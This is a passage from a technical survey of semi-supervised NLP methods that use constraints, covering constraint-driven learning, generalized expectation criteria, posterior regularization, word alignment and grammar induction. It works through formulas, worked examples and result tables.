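A few rules produced most of the improvement. In Chang's later experiments with five labeled citations, self-labeling alone reached 64.6%. Adding the punctuation rule raised this to 71.2%, about half the gain from all twelve rules, which reached 77.7%. The rule that each field appears only once added 1.4 points with self-labeling but only 0.2 without it. The rule about the first field made almost no difference.

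Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*, analyze the two uses of rules mathematically. Let R(f) be the error of a model f and V(f) the rate at which it breaks a rule. Suppose training minimizes R(f) + ρV(f) and so selects the model f_ρ. If f₀ is the model with the lowest error and f_∞ the one with the fewest violations, then

R(f₀) ≤ R(f_ρ) ≤ R(f₀) + ρ(V(f₀) − V(f_∞))

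The penalty can therefore select a model with more error than the best one available, even with unlimited data. But it also narrows the set of models the learner chooses from, which helps when labels are few. At test time, applying a rule lowers the error if and only if the model breaks the rule more often than the correct labels do. The training analysis covers a penalty in the loss function, not self-labeling, but it is consistent with the table, where training with rules helped less as the number of labels grew.

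### Why soft rules did better

Some correct labelings break the rules. For example, fields in most advertisements change only at punctuation or a new line, but in some they change elsewhere. A hard rule excludes the correct labeling of those advertisements, no matter how high its learned score is.

Chang and colleagues compared hard and soft rules on advertisements, using 100 labeled examples and no self-labeling. Accuracy was 76.3% without rules, 78.7% with hard rules and 80.6% with soft rules, so hard rules improved accuracy by slightly more than half as much as soft ones.

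In Chang's later experiments with self-labeling, soft rules scored higher than hard rules on advertisements at every training size, by 0.9 points with five labels and 2.4 with 100. On citations, soft rules were clearly ahead only with 300 labels, at 94.3% against 92.8%. With five labels, hard rules were slightly ahead, at 78.2% against 77.7%. A model trained on so little data makes many mistakes that a strict rule can correct, and five citations give little evidence of how often each rule has exceptions.

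Anzaroot, Passos and colleagues, in *Learning Soft Linear Constraints with Application to Citation Field Extraction*, found a similar difference with a stronger model and a larger dataset. They started from a conditional random field and automatically generated hundreds of candidate rules, such as "a thesis should come with a school". They kept a rule only if the model's predictions broke it at least 2.75 times as often as the correct labelings did, a stricter version of the condition Wang and colleagues later derived. They then learned a penalty for each of the 628 remaining rules from labeled citations, and about a third of the penalties were zero.

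The model's F1 score for whole fields was 94.44 without these rules, 94.60 when all of them were hard and 95.39 when they were soft. This comparison is biased toward soft rules, because Anzaroot and colleagues chose the rules for use with penalties and correct citations often break some of them. For example, one rule discouraged a title and a language note from appearing together, but the soft version still correctly labeled a citation to a Russian article that had both.

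### Learned penalties and a clearer objective

Chang's thesis revised constraint-driven learning so that it learns a separate penalty for each rule and keeps only the best labeling of each unlabeled example. The thesis also stated what the procedure maximizes. Goldwasser and colleagues credit the learned penalties and the revised algorithm to a 2012 journal article by Chang, Ratinov and Roth.

The penalty depends on how often the labeled data break the rule. If violations of rule k occur at a fraction Pₖ of the words, then

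ρₖ = −log(Pₖ / (1 − Pₖ))

A rule with one violation per 1,000 words gets a penalty of about 6.9, using natural logarithms. As violations become rarer, the penalty grows without limit and the rule approaches a hard constraint.

The new objective is the total score of the unlabeled examples, which the algorithm maximizes over the model's parameters, the penalties and the labelings together. It first holds the parameters and penalties fixed and searches for the best labelings, then holds the labelings fixed and re-estimates the parameters and penalties by counting. Neither step can lower the score if the search is exact, but Chang used beam search, which can miss the best labeling. Chang also still mixed in the initial model, which the objective does not include. The thesis gives the initial model's weight as 0.1 in one place and 0.9 in another. Chang also describes the method as a constrained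 form of hard EM, which commits to one labeling instead of weighing them all.

The changes had little effect on accuracy. With rules in both training and testing, the revised method scored 77.7% from five labeled citations (77.8% in 2007), 85.1% from 20 (86.1% in 2007) and 94.3% from 300 (93.5% in 2007). Its main advantages were that it had a stated objective and no longer needed one hand-tuned penalty for all the rules.

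Large language models can now parse citations after seeing only one or two examples in a prompt. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Reference Extraction and Parsing* (Zhu, Colavizza and Romanello, 2026) compared several of them with GROBID, a widely used system trained on labeled citations. GROBID was best on English journal articles similar to its training data, but several language models matched or beat it on German and multilingual references. Every model had to return its answer in a fixed format. This is also a constraint, but a very weak one, because a format check can confirm that the "title" entry exists but not that it contains the title. The models learned how citations work mostly from their earlier training on text.

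### Matching names across alphabets without labels

Constraint-driven learning got its starting point from labels, and Chang calls a good starting point essential. Haghighi and Klein's prototype method, which needs no labeled documents, reached only 53.75% on one of the two datasets with its example words as the only constraints. According to Chang and colleagues, the prototype method did about as well as their own method with ten labels once it extended the fields to words similar to the examples.

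Chang, Goldwasser and colleagues (2009) used no labeled examples in *Unsupervised Constraint Driven Learning For Transliteration Discovery*. Given an English name and a list of words in another language, their system has to find the word that spells the same name. It starts from a romanization table, which gives the most common English equivalent of each foreign character. Character pairs in the table get a weight of 0, and all others get −1.

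To compare two words, the system matches their characters to maximize the total weight, then divides that total by the length of the foreign word. Hard rules require that each character match exactly one character or a blank, that matches keep their order, and that neither word be twice as long as the other. For example, "Lev" and the Russian "Лев" score 0, because all three pairs of letters are in the table. A three-letter word with no matching letters scores −1.

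The system treats the highest-scoring word for each name as correct and the other permitted words as incorrect. It then trains a classifier on these guesses to get new weights, and repeats the process. Researchers can also add rules for a particular language, such as which Chinese sounds can stand for an English "r". The table shows the percentage of names for which the top-ranked word was correct, before and after 20 rounds of training.

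| Information supplied | Chinese | Russian | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanization table | 0.5 → 0.3 | 1.0 → 1.3 | 1.7 → 0.7 |
| Table and general rules | 67.1 → 82.2 | 74.3 → 86.7 | 45.0 → 76.0 |
| Table, general rules and language rules | 73.4 → 84.7 | 79.3 → 90.0 | 66.0 → 85.0 |

Without rules, almost every initial guess was wrong, so training on the guesses could not help. The version without rules counted all pairs of characters in nearby positions, so even a correct match was penalized for letters that do not correspond. The general rules fixed this by selecting one consistent matching, and training then corrected many of the remaining errors. Language rules helped most in Hebrew, where Chang and colleagues suspect the romanization table was poor.

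These tests were fairly easy, since each list had only a few hundred words and always included the right one. On a harder Russian test with 50,648 candidate words from news articles, the system found 73% of the names. An earlier system that started from 20 labeled pairs found 41%, or 63% when it also compared how often the words appeared in the news over time. In Hebrew, the new system did about as well as a supervised system trained on 250 labeled pairs.

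The method needed no labeled pairs of names, but it relied on the romanization table to determine which letters correspond. The general rules treat all letters alike, so they would be equally compatible with a table that consistently exchanged "L" and "M". Merialdo's dictionary similarly determined which tags a word could take.

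## Classifying documents from labeled words

Someone who wants to separate messages about hockey from messages about baseball may have no labels but know that a message containing "puck" is probably about hockey. Haghighi and Klein used this kind of knowledge, in the form of prototypes, to tag the words of a text. Druck, Mann and McCallum (2008) used it to classify whole documents in *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria*. They call "puck" a labeled feature, and this report calls it a *labeled word*. The person labels no documents and states only the constraint that most documents containing "puck" are about hockey.

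### Scoring a model by its averages

A *generalized expectation (GE) criterion* is a term in the training objective that scores how well a model meets an expectation constraint. In *Generalized Expectation Criteria*, McCallum, Mann and Druck (2007) allow any score, such as the distance from a target or a penalty that applies only when the model assigns fewer than 70% of the documents containing "ice" to hockey. They argue that people find it easier to state such expectations than to choose good weights for a model, because the weights interact in complicated ways.

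Druck and colleagues use logistic regression with word counts as the input. For each labeled word k, they average the model's predictions over the Cₖ unlabeled documents that contain it:

p̃ₖ(y) = (1/Cₖ) Σ p(y | x), summed over the documents x that contain word k

Training then maximizes

O(θ) = −Σₖ D(p̂ₖ ‖ p̃ₖ) − Σⱼ θⱼ²/(2σ²)

The first sum has one Kullback–Leibler divergence per labeled word, from the target distribution p̂ₖ to the model's average. The second is a *Gaussian prior*, which penalizes large values for all the model's weights, including those of unlabeled words. Druck and colleagues set σ to 1.

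The targets are very rough. The class the person indicates gets 90% of the probability, and the other classes share the remaining 10% equally. For "puck", the target is 0.9 for hockey and 0.1 for baseball. Druck and colleagues did not ask people for percentages because they doubted that people could estimate them accurately. An untrained model gives each class a probability of 0.5 for every document, so the divergence for "puck" is 0.37 (using natural logarithms). The divergence falls to zero when the average probability of hockey reaches 0.9, whichever documents the model treats as exceptions.

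### How "goal" gets its weight

With two classes, the gradient takes a simple form. Let p(x) be the model's probability that document x is about hockey, and p̃ the average of p(x) over the C documents containing "puck". The "puck" term pushes the hockey weight of any word j upward by

(0.9/p̃ − 0.1/(1 − p̃)) × (1/C) Σ xⱼ p(x)(1 − p(x))

where xⱼ counts how often word j occurs in x, and the sum covers only the documents with "puck". The first factor is the same for every word, and it shrinks to zero as the average approaches the target. The second depends on how often word j occurs alongside "puck".

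At the start of training, when every p(x) is 0.5, the expression equals 0.4 times the average count of word j in these documents. If "goal" occurs once in half of them, its push is 0.2. A word that never occurs with "puck" gets no push. Common words such as "the" also get a push, but the labeled baseball words push them in the opposite direction.

Many models still fit the targets equally well, because the model has far more weights than there are labeled words. Suppose every "puck" document contains "puck" once, "goal" once and nothing else informative. The model gives these documents a probability of 0.9 whenever the two weights add up to 2.2. The penalty from the Gaussian prior is 2.2²/2 = 2.4 if all the weight is on "puck" but only 1.2 if each word has a weight of 1.1, so the prior selects the even split. A new message that contains "goal" but not "puck" then gets a hockey probability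 of 0.75, instead of the 0.5 it would get with all the weight on "puck".

The prior is the inductive bias here, and a different prior might not have the same effect. For example, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights would be 2.2 for both models, so it would not favor either.

Druck and colleagues measured how much the unlabeled words contribute. A clustering program selected candidate words, and a simulated expert labeled the informative ones and discarded the rest. The expert used the hidden document labels, so these results still depend on labels. The table gives F1 as a percentage, averaged over the classes.

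| Task | Words labeled (average) | Labeled words vote | Classifier trained on the votes | GE, labeled words only | GE, all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey or baseball | 11 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 85.3 | 91.5 |
| Medicine or space | 14 | 85.7 | 86.2 | 86.7 | 92.7 |
| 20 newsgroups | 270 | 49.3 | 51.4 | 58.5 | 66.7 |
| Good or bad film review | 5 | 61.6 | 60.8 | 60.7 | 62.3 |

Allowing weights on unlabeled words added 6 to 8 points on the first three tasks but less than 2 on film reviews. The clusters probably grouped the review words by subject, which reveals little about whether the reviewer liked the film. When the simulated expert could choose from the 50 most informative words instead, the score on reviews rose to 79.7.

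### One minute of labeling words

Druck and colleagues also timed three people on three two-class tasks. For each task, a participant went through 100 words and then 100 documents, labeling each or skipping it if it seemed unclear. On messages about IBM or Mac computers, one minute of labeling words produced a classifier with 80% accuracy, while ten minutes of labeling documents produced one with 77%. Over all the tasks, labeling words was 3.7 times faster on average, and the final classifiers were 1.0 percentage point more accurate.

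The document method had some advantages in this comparison. It also learned from the unlabeled documents, and participants were given whichever document the current classifier was least sure of to label next. They had also seen the vocabulary before they started on the documents. Even so, one participant reached 90% on hockey and baseball after 90 seconds of labeling words, when the document method was still at about 50%.

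The participants labeled 96% of the words that the simulated expert would have labeled, but 38% of their choices were words the expert would have discarded. Druck and colleagues found most of these extra words moderately relevant. All three participants labeled "goal" as a hockey word, so in practice the model did not have to learn this association.

This evidence is limited because it comes from three people and a few topics with distinctive vocabularies. With 138 words labeled by other researchers, GE misclassified 49% of the messages across all 20 newsgroups. Those researchers' boosting method needed the same words and at least 400 labeled documents to do as well.

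### Words whose label depends on context

*Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning of Conditional Random Fields* (Mann and McCallum, 2008) extended the method to sequences, using the apartment advertisements from the constraint-driven learning experiments. In these advertisements, the same word can belong to different fields. "Address" usually begins the address field, but in "please include the address of this rental" it belongs to the contact field. The target for "address" is therefore a distribution over fields, which the model has to match on average across the word's occurrences.

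A conditional random field trained with 33 labeled words correctly labeled 68.3% of the words in the test advertisements. Ordinary training on ten fully labeled advertisements gave 64.6%. The targets for the 33 words were rough, with 99% of the probability on each word's most common field. Replacing them with proportions counted from hand-labeled text raised accuracy from 68.3% to 73.0%.

With a fixed number of labels, covering more words improved accuracy more than measuring each word precisely. Mann and McCallum got about 65% accuracy when they used 1,000 labels on whole advertisements. Accuracy rose to 72% when they used the same number on occurrences of 33 chosen words, and to nearly 76% with 99 chosen words, even though the added words were more ambiguous. One labeled occurrence per word was too few, because it could be an exception.

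Mann and McCallum report savings of up to tenfold. This assumes that labeling an isolated word takes no longer than labeling a word within a full advertisement. They also used statistics from labeled advertisements to select the words.

### Choosing which words to ask about

*Active learning* lets the program choose its questions. Druck, Settles and McCallum (2009), in *Active Learning by Labeling Features*, retrain the model after each round of questions and then rank the unlabeled words by

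log(Cₖ) × (average entropy of the model's predictions wherever word k occurs)

where Cₖ is now the number of occurrences. Entropy measures how unsure a prediction is. Adding up the entropy instead of averaging it would favor frequent words, and a plain average would favor very rare ones, so the logarithm is a compromise. The person can skip a word that has no clear label.

The researchers simulated ten minutes of labeling, allowing 4 seconds to label a word as a sign of a particular field, 2 seconds to skip it, and 0.7 seconds for each word of a fully labeled example. The table gives the final percentage of words labeled correctly.

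| What the program asks about | Apartment advertisements | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole examples, most uncertain first | 57.9 | 83.2 |
| Words chosen at random | 64.8 | 83.7 |
| Most frequent words | 71.6 | 79.8 |
| Words ranked by the formula | 74.6 | 88.1 |

They estimate that constraint-driven learning needed 300 labeled citations, or about two hours of labeling, to beat this result. The simulated expert again knew the true labels. In a test with three real users, all got better results from labeling words than from labeling whole examples.

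### When a labeled word misleads

Many later systems skip the averages and use *seed words* to label documents directly, so that any document containing "windows" is labeled as being about computers. Dong, Wang and Shang (2023) found in *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art* that between 11% and 32% of these labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. For example, a complaint about power windows in cars was put in the computer class because it contained "windows", and a report about a circuit judge was put in science because it contained "circuit".

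The errors are harmful because they are systematic. A classifier trained on these labels learns to associate "windows" with computers, so it also assigns the car message the wrong label with high confidence, and discarding its least confident labels does not remove the error. When Dong and colleagues introduced the same number of errors at random, the classifier's confidence did help find them.

To fix this, they delete the seed words from the documents before training the classifier that checks the labels. The classifier then has to classify the car message by words like "seats" and "cruise". On one version of the 20 newsgroups data, a classifier trained on all the seed-word labels scored 80.1%. Deleting the seed words and keeping only the more confident half of the labels raised this to 86.4%. Keeping only the correct labels, which requires knowing the answers, gave 90.6%.

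Deleting words at random also works and doesn't require a list of the seed words. If a document has one seed word and 27 other informative words, deleting each word with probability 0.88 removes the seed word and leaves at least one of the others about 85% of the time.

GE handles occasional exceptions better than direct labeling because it never assigns a class to a single document. If one "circuit" document in ten is about a judge, its other words can move it toward politics while the average still meets the target. But if the person is wrong about the collection as a whole, GE trains the model toward a false target. If most documents containing "windows" are about cars, for example, the gradient raises the computer weight of "seats" for the same reason it raised the hockey weight of "goal".

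In *Robustly Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Text Classification*, Liu and Huang (2015) observe that researchers had rarely examined how sensitive such methods are to the knowledge people supply. They add three regularization terms to GE to make it more robust.

### Class names and language models

Language models already associate "puck" with hockey, so a person can now supply only the class names. The survey *Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (2025) describes several ways to do this, such as instructing a model to choose a class or having it write training examples for each one. *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025) uses a language model to label the unlabeled texts and then trains a smaller classifier on those labels, much as earlier systems did with labels from seed words.

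Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025), in *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, compared GPT-4, given no examples, with a classifier trained on all the labeled data, using 32 datasets in eight languages. GPT-4 did better at judging sentiment but worse on the three other tasks, and the gap tended to grow with the number of classes.

Newer models do well even with many classes. In *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories without labeled examples, and it got 86.0% right. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, got 68.8% right from the category names alone and 74.8% with one labeled message per category.

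Wu and colleagues then had the large model write a definition and keywords for each category, along with rules for telling similar categories apart. A search program used the definitions and keywords to find the 15 most likely categories for each message, and the small model chose among them with 77.5% accuracy. The large model thus replaced the people who labeled words for Druck and colleagues. Writing this material cost $3.40 once. Classifying 1,000 messages then cost $0.06, compared with $4.11 for using the large model directly, so the smaller system becomes cheaper after about 840 messages.

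Other constraints can correct a language model's labels. *When Links Mislead* (Cui and Jia, 2026) uses the links between web pages, which help only where linked pages tend to share a class. Cui and Jia estimate this tendency without true labels by measuring how well the language model's labels agree across links with a second method's predictions. With one GPT-4o label per page, their system averaged 74.0% accuracy on eleven collections, 6 points above an earlier method that also used links.

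Expectation targets are also still used, though recent examples set them for whole classes instead of single words. A language model probably gains little from a target for "puck", but it can't infer from one document how common each class is. *Substituting Data Annotation with Balanced Updates and Collective Loss* (2023) penalizes a model when its average probability for a class over the training texts differs from the class's expected frequency. Without this penalty, the model might give a rare class a low probability on every text and never predict it. *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Zero-shot Pseudolabels* (2025) adjusts a pretrained model's predictions on audio clips to match known class proportions, usually assuming that all classes are equally common.

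The assumption that all classes are equally common can be wrong, just as a seed word can be misleading. *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach* (2026) describes an image classification system that tests this assumption. The system first adjusts a pretrained model's predictions so that all classes are equally common, then re-estimates the proportions from the images. If more than half of the original imbalance returns, the system treats the imbalance as real and drops the equal-proportions target.

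## Aligning translations and inducing grammar with expectation constraints

Generalized expectation criteria become slow when each output is a whole structure, such as a tag sequence or a parse tree. Computing the gradient requires tracking how each constrained quantity varies with every feature of the model, which usually squares the running time for tag sequences. *Posterior regularization*, the method that Ganchev and colleagues used to require a verb per sentence on average, avoids this slowdown by applying the constraint to a second distribution instead of directly to the model. Researchers have used it to match words between translated sentences and to learn grammar without annotated trees, two tasks in which maximizing likelihood alone tends to produce the wrong structure.

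### A constrained E-step

Let X be the unlabeled sentences, Y their hidden tags, and p(Y | X) the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to each tagging. This distribution is the model's *posterior*. The designer chooses a quantity φ(X, Y) and a bound b, which define a constraint set

Q = {q : E_q[φ(X, Y)] ≤ b}

where q is any distribution over taggings and E_q is the average under it. For the verb constraint, φ is minus the number of verbs in a sentence and b is −1. Training then maximizes

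J(θ) = L(θ) − min over q in Q of D(q ‖ p(Y | X))

where L(θ) is the log-likelihood and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The model's posterior may stay outside Q, but the objective falls as it moves further away. If Q contains only one distribution, with all its probability on one tagging, the objective becomes the log-probability of the sentences together with that tagging, which is ordinary supervised learning.

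Only one step of EM has to change. Define

F(q, θ) = L(θ) − D(q ‖ p(Y | X))

In ordinary EM, the E-step maximizes F over q, which gives the posterior, and the M-step maximizes F over θ. In posterior regularization, the E-step must choose q from Q, so it picks the member of Q closest to the posterior. The M-step is the same, except that its counts come from the constrained q.

The objective J can never fall from one round to the next. Suppose the E-step finds q₁ for the parameters θ₀, so that F(q₁, θ₀) = J(θ₀). The M-step moves to parameters θ₁ that make F at least as high, and the next E-step can always keep q₁ if it finds nothing better. Therefore

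J(θ₁) ≥ F(q₁, θ₁) ≥ F(q₁, θ₀) = J(θ₀)

As with EM, this does not guarantee that training reaches the highest maximum.

Finding the closest q looks difficult, because q has a separate probability for every tagging. With 12 tags, a sentence of 20 words has about 4 × 10²¹ taggings. But the problem has a simple solution. Give the constraint a multiplier λ ≥ 0, add λ(E_q[φ] − b) to the divergence, and set the derivative with respect to each q(Y) to zero. The result is

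q(Y) = p(Y | X) exp(−λφ(X, Y)) / Z(λ)

where Z(λ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The only unknown left is λ, and its best value maximizes −bλ − log Z(λ). If the posterior already meets the constraint, λ is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise λ rises until the average reaches the bound. With several constraints, there is one multiplier for each.

The calculation stays fast because the number of verbs in a sentence is a sum over its words, so the factor exp(−λφ) splits into one factor of e^λ for each verb. In a hidden Markov model, multiplying the weight of every verb tag by e^λ lets the algorithm that computed the original posterior also compute q. The algorithm has to run several times per sentence to find λ.

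### Two words that need a verb

Suppose a sentence has two words, and the model independently gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 of being verbs. The expected number of verbs is 0.5, but the constraint requires at least 1.

The solution multiplies each word's odds of being a verb by e^λ. The odds start at 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 and 0.3/0.7 = 3/7. Two probabilities sum to 1 when their odds multiply to 1, so

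e^(2λ) × 1/4 × 3/7 = 1

which gives e^λ ≈ 3.06. The verb probabilities rise to 0.433 and 0.567. The table compares this result with a hard rule that excludes every tagging without a verb.

| Which words are verbs | Original model | One verb on average | A verb in every tagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0 |
| First only | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Second only | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
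| Both | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The expectation constraint leaves a probability of about 0.25 that the sentence has no verb, balanced by an equal probability that it has two. It also doesn't determine which word is the verb, and the second word remains more likely only because the model already favored it. In the M-step, the two words count as 0.433 and 0.567 of a verb, and evidence from other sentences can still change which one the model prefers.

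Constraint-driven learning, which made the same kind of correction to citations, would use a single tagging. With a large enough penalty for having no verb, the best tagging makes only the second word a verb, so the M-step would count that word as one full verb and the first word as zero. Generalized expectation would adjust the model's parameters directly, without a separate q, to raise the average from 0.5 toward 1. This could also change the tags in other sentences that depend on the same parameters.

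### Four versions of one objective

*Learning From Measurements in Exponential Families* (Liang, Jordan and Klein, 2009) takes a more general view, treating a constraint as a *measurement*, a possibly noisy reading of some total over the hidden labels, such as the number of verbs. A label is also a measurement, because it reveals the output for one example. Given a prior over the parameters and a model of the noise, Bayes' rule determines which parameters are most probable. The exact calculation is usually intractable, because it must consider every possible labeling of the data.

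Ganchev and colleagues show that the other three methods are approximations to this calculation. The exact method considers how well each labeling fits the measurement and then averages over labelings. Generalized expectation averages first and considers only how well the average fits. Posterior regularization replaces the model's average with that of a nearby distribution q, and constraint-driven learning requires q to put all its probability on one labeling. For the two-word sentence, with no noise in the measurement, the methods give these penalties:

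| Method | Penalty | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact measurement | −ln of the probability that there is a verb | −ln 0.44 = 0.82 |
| Posterior regularization | Smallest divergence to a distribution with one verb on average | 0.29 |
| Constraint-driven learning | −ln of the probability of the best tagging with a verb | −ln 0.24 = 1.43 |
| Generalized expectation | Depends on how far the model's average is below 1 | Shortfall of 0.5, times a chosen weight |

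The exact penalty is the semantic loss from the spam example, applied to a different rule. Posterior regularization has a lower penalty because its constraint is weaker, and constraint-driven learning has a higher one because it counts only one of the valid taggings.

Constraint-driven learning also requires the designer to set the size of each penalty. In posterior regularization, the designer specifies the desired average and the program computes the multiplier. *Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints* derives the same objective from the principle of maximum entropy. Its method was about as accurate as generalized expectation when both were trained from constraints without labels. On citations, where it also had some labels, it improved on constraint-driven learning by 3% to 6%.

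### Matching words between translations

*Word alignment* means linking words in a sentence to the corresponding words in its translation. Translation systems of the time used these links to collect phrases and their translations. The training data are sentences paired with their translations, with no links marked.

A hidden Markov model can treat the alignment as a hidden sequence. In an English-French alignment, for example, the hidden state for each French word is the position of the English word that produced it, or a "null" state if there is none. The model learns how often each English word produces each French word, and how far the English position usually jumps from one French word to the next. It can link each French word to at most one English word, but can link many French words to the same English word.

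EM tends to give rare words too many links. Suppose an English word occurs only once in the corpus, next to a common word that has an unusual French translation in this sentence. With the correct links, the rare word produces its own translation with probability 1, and the common word produces its unusual translation with probability 1/1,000, so the probability of both French words is 1/1,000. If the rare word instead links to both French words, it can produce each with probability 1/2, which makes the probability of both 1/4, or 250 times as high. The common word can't easily match this because its probability is divided among the translations it has in thousands of other sentences. According to Ganchev and colleagues, rare words often end up with four or five links each.

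Graça, Ganchev and Taskar (2010), in *Learning Tractable Word Alignment Models with Complex Constraints*, corrected this with either of two constraints. They used six language pairs drawn from English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. In hand-aligned text, 86% to 98% of the links were one-to-one.

The first constraint is that each source word should have at most one link on average. Enforcing one-to-one links exactly would require summing over all possible matchings, and no fast algorithm is known for this. The average is easy to constrain because the number of links to a word is a sum over the words on the other side. In English–French, the constraint raised the share of one-to-one links from 78% to 97.3%, close to the 98.1% in the hand-aligned text. In English–Portuguese, it raised the share from 84.7% to 95.8%, past the correct figure of 90.8%.

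The second constraint is symmetry. Graça and colleagues trained one model from English to French and another from French to English, and required each possible link to have the same probability under both models. Of the links that at least one model predicted, the share that both predicted rose from 48% without the constraint to 89.9% with it. Symmetry also implies the one-to-one constraint, because each model already limits the number of links on one side.

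Graça and colleagues set each method to find the same share of the correct links as IBM Model 4, a widely used but more complicated alignment model, and then compared precision, the share of predicted links that were correct. Compared with the ordinary hidden Markov model, average precision was 11% higher with the one-to-one constraint, 14% higher with symmetry, and 10% higher with IBM Model 4. For rare words, the constraints improved precision by up to 50 percentage points, though the models missed slightly more of those words' correct links.

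Neither constraint identifies the correct alignment, since a ten-word sentence and its ten-word translation have over three million one-to-one alignments. The likelihood still determines the choice among them, and it favors pairs of words that occur together in many sentences. The constraints help by blocking one way of raising the likelihood, so the parameters can become more accurate for common words as well.

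The constraints also remove some correct links. In one sentence, the French "séance est ouverte" corresponds to the English "house met". The unconstrained model linked "met" to all three French words. Both constraints let "séance" link to "house", but they also removed the correct link from "met" to "est ouverte". In another sentence, "internal" had no French equivalent and "le" had no English one. The two symmetric models made the same mistake of linking these words to each other instead of using the null state.

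Better links improved translation only a little. The better of the two constraints beat ordinary EM in all six translation directions tested, but in five of them it gained less than one point of BLEU. BLEU scores how closely a translation matches a human one, from 0 to 100. The symmetry constraint alone lowered the score in two directions.

Agreement can also help classifiers that use different parts of the input. When two classifiers must give the same distribution over labels, the closest solution comes from multiplying their probabilities for each label, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If there are only two labels, and one classifier gives a label a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5, the agreed probability is 0.75. Ganchev and colleagues used this method to find noun phrases, with one classifier using each word and the other using its neighbors.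 With ten labeled sentences, the method reached an F1 of 78.2, compared with 73.2 for a single model that used both kinds of information. With 500, it did slightly worse than the single model, at 90.6 compared with 91.3.

### Few tags for each word

In the tagging experiments without a dictionary, Johnson used a prior that made each hidden state produce few distinct words. Ganchev and colleagues argue that this is the wrong kind of sparsity. A tag such as "noun" has to cover thousands of words, but each word usually takes only one or two tags.

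Their penalty for a word is the sum, over all tags, of the highest probability that the tag receives at any occurrence of the word. Suppose "run" occurs three times, and the model assigns probability 1 to noun at two occurrences and to verb at the third. The penalty is then 1 + 1 = 2. Another occurrence tagged as a noun or a verb would leave the penalty at 2, but one tagged with certainty as an adjective would raise it to 3.

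This constraint has trivial solutions. Tagging every word as a noun or giving all occurrences of a word the same uncertain prediction results in a penalty of 1 per word, the lowest possible value. The likelihood has to rule out these solutions. For comparison, a tagger trained on hand-tagged English has an average penalty of 1.23.

On English, Portuguese and Bulgarian text, the penalty produced more accurate tags than EM or a sparse prior when several hidden states could match the same tag. When each tag could match only one state, it still beat EM but not always the prior, partly because it divided the nouns among four states. The prior often reached the lowest penalty of the three methods, yet its states were often less informative about the true tags than those of EM, so a low penalty is weak evidence that the tags are right.

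### Few kinds of dependency

The same penalty can limit the kinds of dependency in a grammar. The tag sequence "determiner, adjective, noun, verb" has 30 possible trees without crossing links. If verbs can head nouns, nouns can head determiners and adjectives, and no other combinations are allowed, only one tree remains. Gillenwater and colleagues penalize the number of different parent-child tag pairs instead of specifying which ones to allow, and the model finds a small set that explains the text.

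They applied this to Klein and Manning's dependency model and to extended versions that track more of each word's dependents. The table shows the percentage of words attached to the correct parent in English sentences of up to ten words. Each figure comes from the best setting tried.

| Training method | Original model | Best extended model |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 45.8 | 55.3 |
| Prior that limits the children of each tag | 46.4 | 53.6 |
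| Penalty on the number of parent-child pairs | 62.0 | 64.5 |

The prior probably does worse because it pushes every parent tag toward a few kinds of children, whereas verbs take many kinds and determiners take almost none. The penalty limits only the total across all parent tags. Across twelve languages, with the settings that worked best for English, one version of the penalty beat EM by an average of 6.5 points on the original model.

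Much of the English gain seems to come from the disputed convention about which word heads "the dog". In the extended model, choosing "the" as the head caused seven of EM's fifteen most common kinds of error, 348 wrong attachments in all. The penalty corrected them because nouns often appear without determiners. If determiners headed nouns, a noun without a determiner would need some other kind of parent, and each extra kind adds to the penalty, whereas if nouns head determiners, a noun can have the same kind of parent with or without one.

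So the penalty reversed the result of using the likelihood alone. But it can't determine every convention. In a phrase like "can go", the English annotation makes "can" the head, while the annotations for some other languages make the main verb the head. Gillenwater and colleagues consider both analyses linguistically defensible. Even with the penalty, their English parser chose the main verb, contrary to the English annotation.

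### Borrowing grammar from English

When a language has no annotated trees, a parser for it can learn from parsed translations of its sentences. Ganchev and colleagues used the symmetry constraint to align English sentences with their Bulgarian or Spanish translations, and parsed the English side with a parser trained on annotated trees. Whenever both words of an English dependency had aligned words in the other language, they transferred the dependency to those words.

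Some of the transferred dependencies are wrong because of errors in the alignment, errors in the English parse, or differences between the two languages, so the constraint requires the new parser to keep only 90% of them on average. If a sentence has ten transferred dependencies, the expected number in its tree must be at least nine, but the constraint doesn't specify which ones. The table gives the percentage of words attached correctly after training on 10,000 sentences. The last three rows use Klein and Manning's model.

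| What determines the structure | Bulgarian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Every word attaches to the word on its left | 33.8 | 27.9 |
| Likelihood alone, best result | 55.4 | 41.7 |
| Transferred dependencies, completed at random into one tree | 66.5 | 68.2 |
| At least 90% of transferred dependencies on average | 67.8 | 69.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from the English trees, since even random completion does far better than likelihood alone. The looser constraint added 1.3 points in each language, or about 3 points with a different parsing model. The method needs English trees and part-of-speech taggers for all the languages, but no Bulgarian or Spanish trees.

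### Thirteen rules for six languages

*Using Universal Linguistic Knowledge to Guide Grammar Induction* (Naseem, Chen and colleagues) replaced the translations with thirteen rules about which parts of speech can depend on which. For example, verbs can head nouns, pronouns and adverbs; nouns can head adjectives and articles; and prepositions can head nouns. The rules don't specify word order, so the same list can be used for different languages.

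A single expectation constraint requires at least 80% of the dependencies in a corpus to match one of the thirteen rules. The remaining 20% allows for constructions specific to a language. The parser also divides each part of speech into finer groups of words. The table gives accuracy on sentences of up to ten words, using hand-annotated parts of speech.

| Language | Klein and Manning's model | Joint learning from several languages | Thirteen rules |
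|---|---|---|---|
| English | 47.1 | 62.3 | 71.9 |
| Danish | 33.5 | 41.6 | 51.9 |
| Portuguese | 38.5 | 63.0 | 71.5 |
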